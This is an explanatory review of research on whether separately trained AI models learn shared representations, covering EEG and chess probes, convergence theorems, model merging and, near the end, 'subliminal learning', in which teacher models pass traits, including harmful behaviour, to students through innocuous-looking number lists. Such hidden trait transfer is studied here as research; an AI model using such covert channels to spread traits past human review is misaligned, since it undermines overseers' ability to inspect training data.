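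Brain recordings are another kind of data that people did not write. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 EEG models from five families on recordings of six people watching three hours of a television comedy. It rated each model by how well its vectors predicted standard properties of the signal, such as strength in different frequency bands.

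EEG changes gradually, so any model will represent moments close together in time similarly. Ordinary shuffling would destroy this smoothness and make the chance level too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one model's whole sequence in time relative to the other's. Against this stricter baseline, all 78 pairs of models shared more neighbours than expected by chance, and 75 had higher CKA than expected by chance. Within each family, the models with better ratings also agreed more with other families on both measures. Having more weights did not consistently increase agreement.

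This fits the idea that capable models converge, but part of the result may come from the rating itself, since two models that both preserve the strength of each frequency band will tend to agree about which moments are similar. Agreement between EEG models and language models that read descriptions of the scenes rose with the rating when measured by CKA, but not consistently when measured by neighbour overlap. Waehner and colleagues caution that they had few models, few people and only one dataset.

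### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether its network had learned to represent the concepts human players use. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position, such as 1 if a player can capture the opponent's queen and 0 if not. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a program that evaluates positions using rules people wrote.

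For each layer and stage of training, the researchers fitted a probe to predict the concept from the network's internal state. They limited the probe to a small share of the numbers in that state, so that it could not compute much of the concept itself, and scored it on new positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

The probe's score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position exceeded 0.75 partway through the network. Probes could also detect threats of checkmate and chances to capture the queen. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's internal state than from the board, and most of these began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

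Some concepts were hard or impossible to recover, including several about pawns. The network may not represent them, or it may spread them over more numbers than the probe was allowed to use. McGrath and colleagues also stress that a successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept, since the probe may have found something else that usually occurs with it. This is evidence mainly for the weakest of the six senses of sharing, having the same information, though here the information is in a form that is easy to read.

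The largest errors show how design can affect a category. In twelve positions, the probe's score was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's own, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish has separate code that looks further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's network has to account for some upcoming captures itself. The two programs' measures of a good position differed slightly because the programs divided the work between evaluation and search differently.

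AlphaZero is strong evidence that human data isn't necessary for learning human concepts. But the rules of chess make some categories almost unavoidable, since a player who fails to notice that a queen is in danger will lose. Few parts of the world have such definite rules. Even in chess, AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games.

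### Reinforcement learning

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers now use this method on language models too, often by rewarding a model only if its final answer to a problem is correct. Unlike training to imitate text, this doesn't require the model's reasoning to match human wording, so one might expect separate models to become less alike. There is little direct evidence on whether their internal representations do.

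The best evidence of drift concerns written language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured how far a model's writing departs from human writing using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*))

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability that a person would write *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the model would. Suppose people use two phrases equally often. *D* is 0.51 if the model uses them 90% and 10% of the time, and 3.9 if it uses them 99.99% and 0.01% of the time.

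Sullivan and Koller proved that training on final answers allows *D* to grow without limit, while imitation keeps it below a fixed bound. *D* also becomes infinite if a model stops using one common phrase, so unlimited growth need not mean a dramatic change. Nor does the theorem show that such growth is typical. In their experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn tasks that the original model could not already do. Separate runs that began with the same model and the same data developed distinct ways of writing. Sullivan and Koller warn that one such model might eventually be unable to follow another's reasoning. Their warning is close to Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs with the same code would think in different languages, but it concerns the words the models write rather than their internal states.

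Reinforcement learning can leave a model's internal features mostly unchanged. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights through reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the original model and all its later versions together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten features changed much, mostly near the output. Those that grew stronger were for arithmetic symbols, line breaks and the start of new steps, while some features for the content of the problems grew weaker.

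When Du and colleagues strengthened the growing features in the original model, its share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. They also examined 29 problems that a related model could solve only after training if it always chose its most likely next word. With 64 tries, the original version of that model solved all 29 at least once. In these tests, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities easier to bring out, but longer training added some reasoning ability, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

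If two runs each stay this close to the original model, they must also stay fairly close to each other, at least in the average strength of their features. But Du and colleagues studied small models on problems that were mostly within reach already, whereas Sullivan and Koller found drift on tasks that were new to the model. The two results are compatible, and neither shows what happens inside large models that train for a long time on problems no earlier model could solve. AlphaZero is the closest example of a system that learned so much from reward alone, and human concepts developed in much the same way in both of its training runs.

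## Is there a mathematical reason to expect agreement?

The experiments so far show how much particular networks agree. A proof could show that any two systems that learn well enough must agree, including systems nobody has built yet. Researchers have proved several results like this, each under its own conditions. Others have proved that agreement can fail when such conditions hold only approximately.

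### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues supported the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with an argument about an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Each sense or instrument records every event in its own way, such as a picture or a word. Huh and colleagues assumed that records match events one to one, so the same event always gives the same record and different events give different ones.

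A contrastive learner in this world learns to tell pairs of records that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It gives each record a vector, and compares two vectors by multiplying and adding their entries, as in the fruit example. For records *a* and *b*, the ideal learner's total is

*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + *c*

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that two neighbouring records are *a* and *b*, *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities of each record alone, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than by chance. Suppose apples make up 10% of events, trees 20%, and 6% of neighbouring pairs are an apple and a tree. The share expected by chance is 2%, so the pointwise mutual information is log 3, or about 1.1.

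Because records match events one to one, the word "apple" appears near the word "tree" exactly as often as a picture of an apple appears near a picture of a tree. A learner trained only on text and a learner trained only on pictures therefore have the same totals, apart from the constant. Subtracting each learner's average vector leaves two sets of vectors that can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

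Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours by comparing how often colours occur near each other in small photographs with how language models represent colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The one-to-one assumption is the weak point, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) acknowledges. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a person sees. The paper suggests that when two kinds of record carry different information, agreement can rise only to a limit set by the information the records share. It also offers pointwise mutual information as one candidate for what networks converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on what that is.

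### When training pairs decide the answer

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a similar theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar vectors to two inputs that the developer treats as related, called a "positive pair". A separate training rule stops the network from giving every input the same vector.

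Suppose an image network and a text network learn separately from one-to-one records of the same world, and their positive pairs link the same things at the same rates. Then both networks are solving the same problem in different coordinates. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both will reach it if training fully succeeds.

Balestriero and LeCun proved that the solution is unique for one common form of the second rule, under a further condition. A network with *k* numbers per vector learns the *k* strongest patterns in the table of which things the pairs link. The *k*th pattern must be stronger than the next one, because a tie would let two networks learn different patterns. If the two networks' pairs differ somewhat, their disagreement is at most proportional to the difference between their tables, divided by the gap in strength between those two patterns.

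Balestriero and LeCun explain the theorem using the case where a positive pair is two observations of one scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, found a problem with this case. If each observation fully identifies its scene, such pairs never link different scenes, so training gives no reason to place an apple closer to a pear than to a car.

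The smallest case has three scenes and one number per vector. If the scenes are equally common, these are two possible networks:

| Scene | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| pear | −1.22 | 0.71 |
| car | 0 | −1.41 |

D and E are both perfect solutions because each network gives every observation of a scene the same number, and its numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. But D puts the apple and the pear at opposite ends, while E puts them together, and the two columns have a correlation of zero. Li proved that networks with longer vectors can be just as unrelated if there are enough scenes. With 60 scenes and eight numbers per vector, perfect solutions can vary in 436 independent ways, and rotations account for only 28 of them.

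This does not refute the theorem, because its general form allows positive pairs that link different but related scenes. Such pairs show the network which things belong together, as events close together in time do in Huh and colleagues' argument. Under the theorem, agreement therefore comes from the training pairs. Li also objected that a caption describes only part of a picture, so Balestriero and LeCun's own experiments don't meet the one-to-one condition. They are still evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because next-word prediction needed 42 times as many samples as training on different descriptions of one scene to reach the same overlap with an image network.

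*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that does not need a one-to-one match. It uses artificial languages whose sentences come from a hierarchy of rules. Two languages share the upper, more abstract rules but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, so one meaning can have many wordings. The best way to predict the next word is to work up from the words to the abstract levels and then back down.

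If a network's layers follow these steps, a sentence and its translation should have the most similar neighbours in the middle layers. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers, including some trained separately on each language. The match was incomplete even in the middle layers, because a network still needs details of the wording to predict the next word. The researchers built the shared levels into the languages, so the theory explains how networks could agree if real languages have such levels, but it does not show that real languages have them.

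### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) considered any two agents that learn about the same environment, whether or not they are neural networks. The agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but may explain them using different latents, which are variables that neither can observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers.

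Their answer uses two conditions on a latent and the observable parts of a system:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, the parts are independent, so learning about one part reveals nothing more about the others.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to work out the latent.

A natural latent meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Distant regions of the gas are nearly independent of each other once the temperature is known, and a thermometer in any region gives nearly the same reading.

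A coin of unknown bias works the same way. Suppose Alice sees 1,000 tosses and Bob sees a different 1,000. The bias mediates between the two runs, because someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about Bob's run from Alice's. The bias is also nearly redundant, because either run alone gives a good estimate of it.

The two observers can start with different beliefs and still nearly agree. Suppose each run contains 700 heads. If Alice began by considering every bias equally likely, her estimate is now 0.700. If Bob began by leaning toward a fair coin, as if he had already seen ten heads and ten tails, his is 0.696. Only an observer who began by ruling out biases near 0.7, or who was extremely confident in a different bias, would reach a very different estimate.

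According to the theorem, any variable that mediates between the parts must determine any variable that is redundant over them. Let *M* be a mediator, and let *R* be a variable that can be worked out from either run. For any fixed value of *M*, the two runs are independent, so the values of *R* worked out from each run must also be independent. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it cannot vary. Each value of *M* therefore allows only one value of *R*.

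Bob may never think in terms of bias and might instead explain the tosses by the coin's shape and how its weight is distributed. But if his variables fully explain why the two runs resemble each other, they determine every variable that can be worked out from either run alone, including the bias to the extent that a single run reveals it.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use a complete record of the first run as his latent, because he would then have nothing more to learn about that run from the second. Alice can then be sure of finding her latent in his only if the first run alone determines it. The same reasoning applies to the second run, so her latent must be redundant.

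### Where the guarantee weakens

No finite run reveals the bias exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell calculated the errors for a simpler variable, which is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first run. They measured uncertainty in bits, where a fair toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second run of 1,000 tosses has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

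Once the mediator is known, the remaining uncertainty about a redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. The bias mediates perfectly, so the mediation error here is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Small errors in either condition therefore weaken the guarantee only a little.

The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, because whether a latent is natural can depend on the division. For example, a coin's bias is nearly redundant over long runs of tosses but not over individual tosses, since a single toss reveals very little about it. Some systems have no useful natural latent however one divides them. The theorem does not show how many everyday categories, such as apples, are natural latents. That question falls under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader claim that covers human concepts.

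The theorem's most fragile condition is that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the parts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two almost identical sets of predictions each have a nearly perfect natural latent, but one latent contains many bits of information about the observations and the other contains none. Real systems that learn from different data will never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that they can translate each other's concepts.

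Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers sharing only in the weakest sense, which is having the same information. Bob's latent may be just the raw record of a run, like the brightness values of a photograph, and the function that turns it into Alice's latent may be very complicated.

### Same outputs, same last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a stronger form of agreement for a large family of networks that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. In its last step, such a language model compares its vector for the text so far, *f*(*x*), with a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible next token *y*:

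*p*(*y* | *x*) = *e*^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ *e*^(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

The sum runs over all possible tokens *y*′. For any two tokens, dividing one probability by the other removes the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

log [*p*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *p*(*y*₂ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂))

If two models always give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. With *M* numbers in each vector, *M* such equations are enough to solve for *f*(*x*) if the differences between the token vectors point in *M* independent directions. This requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have that many. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of around a thousand numbers. One fixed matrix therefore turns the first model's *f*(*x*) into the second's for every text.

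Suppose a model has only three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) for "tree", (0, 1) for "table" and (0, 0) for "sky". After "the apple fell from the", it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its *f*(*x*) must then be (log 6, log 3), or (1.79, 1.10). If another model always gives the same probabilities but its vector for "tree" is (2, 0), its *f*(*x*) for this text must be (0.90, 1.10). For every text, the second model's *f*(*x*) is the first model's with the first number halved.

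The same map also works for steering vectors. Adding (1, 0) to the first model's state raises the log ratio of "tree" to "sky" by 1. The map turns this vector into (0.5, 0), which has the same effect in the second model. So if two models have identical outputs, their last-layer representations have the same geometry up to a linear map and play the same causal role.

The theorem does not apply to earlier layers. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were much more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were. This result fits the theorem, but the theorem does not cover the comparison, because the four models give different probabilities and their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

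### Nearly the same is not enough

In practice, two models will have similar but not identical outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations.

The proof works because this divergence gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. If one model gives "sky" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their predictions are practically the same. But the log ratio of "tree" to "sky" differs by 6.9, and the log ratios determine the representation.

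Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of classifiers that use the same set of directions, one per category, but match them to the categories differently. Lengthening the category vectors makes both classifiers more certain of the same answers. In one test, this reduced the divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations stayed at about 0.001 or less, even after the best linear maps were applied.

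A similar rearrangement appeared in trained networks. Two image classifiers with the same design had almost equal test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. This example is less worrying than the theorem because the divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which left little room to put every similar pair of categories side by side.

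Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between outputs, based on how log probabilities vary, even for unlikely answers. They proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations. However, for vectors of *M* numbers, the guarantee is useful only if the distance is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.0005 for *M* = 1,000. Their image classifiers were not close enough to meet this condition. In small artificial tasks, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations. Large networks may therefore develop similar representations because of how they learn, even though similar performance does not guarantee it.

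### Same function, different representation

The layers before the last have even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this exactly for a two-layer linear network, which turns an input *x* into a hidden vector *h* = *W*₁*x* and then into an output *W*₂*h*. Anyone can multiply *W*₁ by an invertible matrix *Q* and undo the change in the next layer:

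(*W*₂*Q*⁻¹)(*QW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

For example, network C's vectors are the same as A's, but with the second number tripled. If C's next layer divides that number by three, A and C give identical outputs even though the pear has a different nearest neighbour in each.

The hidden layer can also carry information that the next layer ignores, and then a linear map between two networks may work in only one direction. Braun and colleagues took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing its answers. In a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, they made the vectors for 1,024 training pictures together form an image of two elephants without changing the network's answers on the whole training set. Networks that compute the same function must keep the information it needs, so they still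 share that information in the weakest sense, but the geometry of their hidden vectors, and which items are neighbours, can be very different.

Such strange arrangements seldom seem to arise by themselves, so Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favour ordinary ones. In the linear case, a network needs a particular arrangement to tolerate noise in its weights, but not to perform well on new data or tolerate noise in its input.

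Suppose a network must output 1 when given 1, and it multiplies its input by two weights. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the second weight changes the output by 0.1 with the first pair and by 1 with the other. The linear networks that best tolerate such errors have small hidden vectors and small output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that all such networks have the same similarities between items, so their hidden vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection.

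This makes more precise one of Huh and colleagues' reasons for expecting convergence, that training favours simple solutions. Ordinary training often leads to small weights, and the digit network had a sensible arrangement before the researchers altered it. But different ways of keeping a network small can favour different geometries. Ziyin and Chuang elaborated on a 2025 proof about another kind of linear network. Most of the best solutions for these networks do not agree, but ordinary training finds one that does. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of another up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in size and learned from different data. The proof also suggests at least six ways this agreement could fail.

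### Which senses of sharing have support

| Result | Sense of sharing it supports | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Same geometry, up to a rotation | Contrastive learning from one-to-one records |
| Balestriero and LeCun | Same geometry, up to a rotation | One-to-one records, matching training pairs and a unique solution |
| Doshi and colleagues | Similar neighbours, mostly in middle layers | Languages with the same abstract levels |
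| Wentworth and Lorell | Same information | Identical predictions about agreed parts |
| Roeder and colleagues | Same geometry up to a linear map, and same causal role | Identical output probabilities, last layer only |
| Braun and colleagues | Same geometry, up to a rotation | Linear networks that best tolerate errors in their weights |

None of these results implies that two networks have matching individual features or can use each other's vectors without translation. Where the theorems determine a geometry, they do so only up to rotation, so two perfect learners with the same code could still represent "apple" with different numbers, as Yudkowsky claims in (a) and (b).

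The theorems are more useful for showing where unshared categories could arise. Two systems might have instruments that record different things, learn from pairs that link different things, or disagree about rare events. Each of these differences removes a reason to expect translation to work, though none makes it impossible.

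## Do developers reuse learned content or learn it again from data?

Developers may not translate between two networks even when it is possible. Yudkowsky's claim (e) was that developers would train a new AI afresh on data rather than import what another system had learned. Many companies that build AI products now reuse what existing models have learned, but those that train the leading models still largely train them afresh on data, as he expected.

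### What developers reuse

The simplest way to reuse learned content is to import a complete set of weights, which some developers publish for anyone to download. A company that wants a model for tax law can fine-tune one of these, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights untouched. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix *W*₀ with

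*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Training adjusts only *B* and *A*. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* scales the change. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but with *r* = 8 the two small matrices contain only 65,536. Developers can share these two matrices, called an adapter, as a small file, but the adapter is of little use without the base model it was trained with.

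Developers also reuse parts of networks. To make a language model that can handle pictures, they often stitch an already trained image network to a language model. They do this by training a small connector that turns the image network's vectors into vectors the language model can process alongside words.

Distillation passes on learned content without copying any weights. A developer collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model to reproduce them. The two models can have completely different designs, and the developer needs only the teacher's text. The student learns more from each word if the teacher's probabilities are also available. For example, if the teacher gives "tree" a probability of 0.6, "table" 0.3 and "sky" 0.1, the student can train on all three probabilities instead of only the word that appears in the teacher's text.

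Older models influence newer ones in other ways too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models now write training data, filter pretraining text, label which answers are better and judge other models' output. A network that starts from random weights may therefore still learn partly from older models.

Developers of leading models nevertheless keep training new ones from scratch. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that training a state-of-the-art system takes about three months. If the first AI able to automate all AI research also takes that long to train, Forethought's simple models suggest that a software intelligence explosion, driven by AIs improving their own software, is unlikely to finish within ten months.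 Finishing that quickly becomes much more plausible if training takes a month or less by the time such an AI is developed, and improvements made after training might speed up progress without any retraining.

Relearning therefore has two opposite effects on the takeoff that Yudkowsky and Hanson debated. It keeps one project's advances from spreading easily to others, but it also slows that project down.

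Developers can have reasons to train a new model from scratch even if its concepts would be compatible with those of existing models. The new model may have more layers or longer vectors, so the old weights no longer fit. Leading models have also learned from much the same text, so combining two of them might add little.

### Why averaging needs a common ancestor

Developers can merge two networks of the same design by averaging their corresponding weights. This often works for two fine-tuned versions of one base model, but it usually fails for networks that started from different random weights, even if they learned the same task equally well.

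The main reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose two networks, P and Q, each have one input *x*, two hidden units and one output, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero:

| | Network P | Network Q | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | *f*(*x*) | *f*(−*x*) | *f*(0) |
| Second hidden unit | *f*(−*x*) | *f*(*x*) | *f*(0) |
| Output | 3 × first + 1 × second | 1 × first + 3 × second | 2 × first + 2 × second |
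| Output when *x* = 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Output when *x* = −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

P and Q compute the same function with their units in opposite orders, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Swapping Q's units first makes the average equal to P.

The units in a 512-unit layer can be ordered in more than 10^1,000 ways, and nothing makes two networks with different random starts end up with the same order. Two copies of one base model start with the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes their weights too little to alter it.

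Researchers have tried to find the right order for networks that lack a common ancestor. They picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every position is a set of weights, so that good networks lie in basins. To test whether two networks share a basin, they measure the loss along the straight line between them:

(1 − *λ*)*θ*_A + *λπ*(*θ*_B)

Here *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the two networks' weights, *π* reorders B's units, and *λ* runs from 0 to 1, with the plain average at 0.5. If the loss rises along the way, there is a barrier between the networks.

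In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three algorithms for finding *π*, the reordering that matches one network's units to another's. They argued that after this reordering, trained networks often lie in nearly a single basin. They joined separately trained ResNet image networks with no barrier, which they believed was a first, using a collection of small photographs. But they also found a counterexample to the single-basin theory. And although the absence of a barrier shows that the networks between the two perform about as well as the originals, their average may still lack some of what either had learned.

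Merging more than two networks is harder. Git Re-Basin aligned each network with the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may not itself lie in a basin, which makes it a poor target. Its method merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Eight networks take three rounds, and the process needs more computation.

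Reordering also requires each unit to have a counterpart in the other model. When Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, only about 1% to 4% of neurons had close matches in the other models. Rotations align language models' internal states much better, but rotating a layer's hidden units generally changes what the network computes, because *f* acts on each unit separately. The weights of separately trained models can therefore be hard to merge even when their internal states are easy to translate.

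### How a preference can pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an unexpected effect of distillation, which they called subliminal learning. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers take a language model and add an instruction such as "You love cats." This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. It might add 654, 823 and 571. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
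3. They fine-tune a student on thousands of these lists. The student is a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B and collected 2,000 answers for each version. The original model chose the cat 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference chose it 2.9% of the time, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose it 91.1% of the time. In a related test, students chose the cat 90.8% of the time when trained on the teacher's numbers, 63.1% when trained on its responses to random gibberish, and 34.3% when trained on its answers to medical questions.

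Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen. Traits also passed from teacher to student models through code and written reasoning, and they included harmful behaviour as well as preferences for particular animals. But transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it a fragile product of LoRA, because in their tests it was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each question. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. With the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers after training mentioned wolves. The figure fell to 13% with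 no system prompt and to 0.9% with one that identified the model as Qwen.

Feng and colleagues traced the middle-rank result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter chose the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights took far more lists to produce a similar effect. Subliminal learning therefore also occurs without LoRA, but its strength depends heavily on how developers train the student.

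### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step *d* that strengthens a trait. For some unrelated input, let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs for that input have then moved by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs, its weights change by

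Δ*θ* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the matching entries of the two steps and adding the results gives

*d*·Δ*θ* = *η*‖*Jd*‖²

This can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's outputs for that input have changed at all, the student's step points at least slightly the same way as the teacher's.

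A simple example is a model with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its output is *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the strength of its trait is *w*₁. A teacher and a student both start with each weight at 1. Raising the teacher's *w*₁ to 1.2 makes it output 2.2, while the student still outputs 2. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises each of its weights by 0.1, because both affect the output equally, so its trait grows from 1 to 1.1. A second student starts with weights of 0.5 and 1.8 and outputs 2.3. Training it to output 2.2 lowers both weights by 0.05, so its trait weakens from 0.5 to 0.45.

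In the language model experiments, the shared starting weights are those of the finished base model, not the random weights it had before training.

The theorem covers only a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts through ordinary training. The experiment used a network that reads handwritten digits and has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs for pictures of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average across 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

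The student's training steps were almost at right angles to those that would have improved its digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the overlap was positive in 78% of steps, and its effect accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, the student's digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, although it copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. In a similar test by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student scored 75% with a shared initialization and 9.5% without one.

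Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal state in roughly one direction, like a steering vector. That shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student learns to reproduce the numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the trait.

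On this account, the effect on numbers is an accident of one model's weights, so another model that loves cats would favour different numbers. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait helped it predict numbers from a copy of itself with that trait. Steering OLMo towards the same traits made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, a different model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also supports the idea that accidental connections matter. Adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student made transfer stronger.

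This resembles the story of the two AIs and the apple. The numbers are in something like a private language. A copy of the teacher can learn about cats from them, but a different model mostly can't. The steering vector is less private, since researchers have moved such vectors between model families by first fitting a map, which a list of numbers doesn't come with.

### Transfer between different base models

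Later experiments showed that a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as random starting weights or the order of training text. Since most cross-model effects were small, they ran many versions of each experiment and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The last column of the table shows the typical rise, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming that animal.

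| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
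| OLMo, different start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has many more successes than chance would produce, but the effect is several times stronger within a single model. Sharing only the random start helps much less than sharing the finished model. A few cross-model students changed a lot, by up to 86 points between Pythia models with the same random start and up to 61 between those with different starts. The largest of these changes often came after long training that also damaged the students' general ability to predict text, so ordinary distillation may not produce them.

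Some of the signal may be less private than the steering account suggests. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's lists began with each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the within-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of simple frequencies seems to vary between models.

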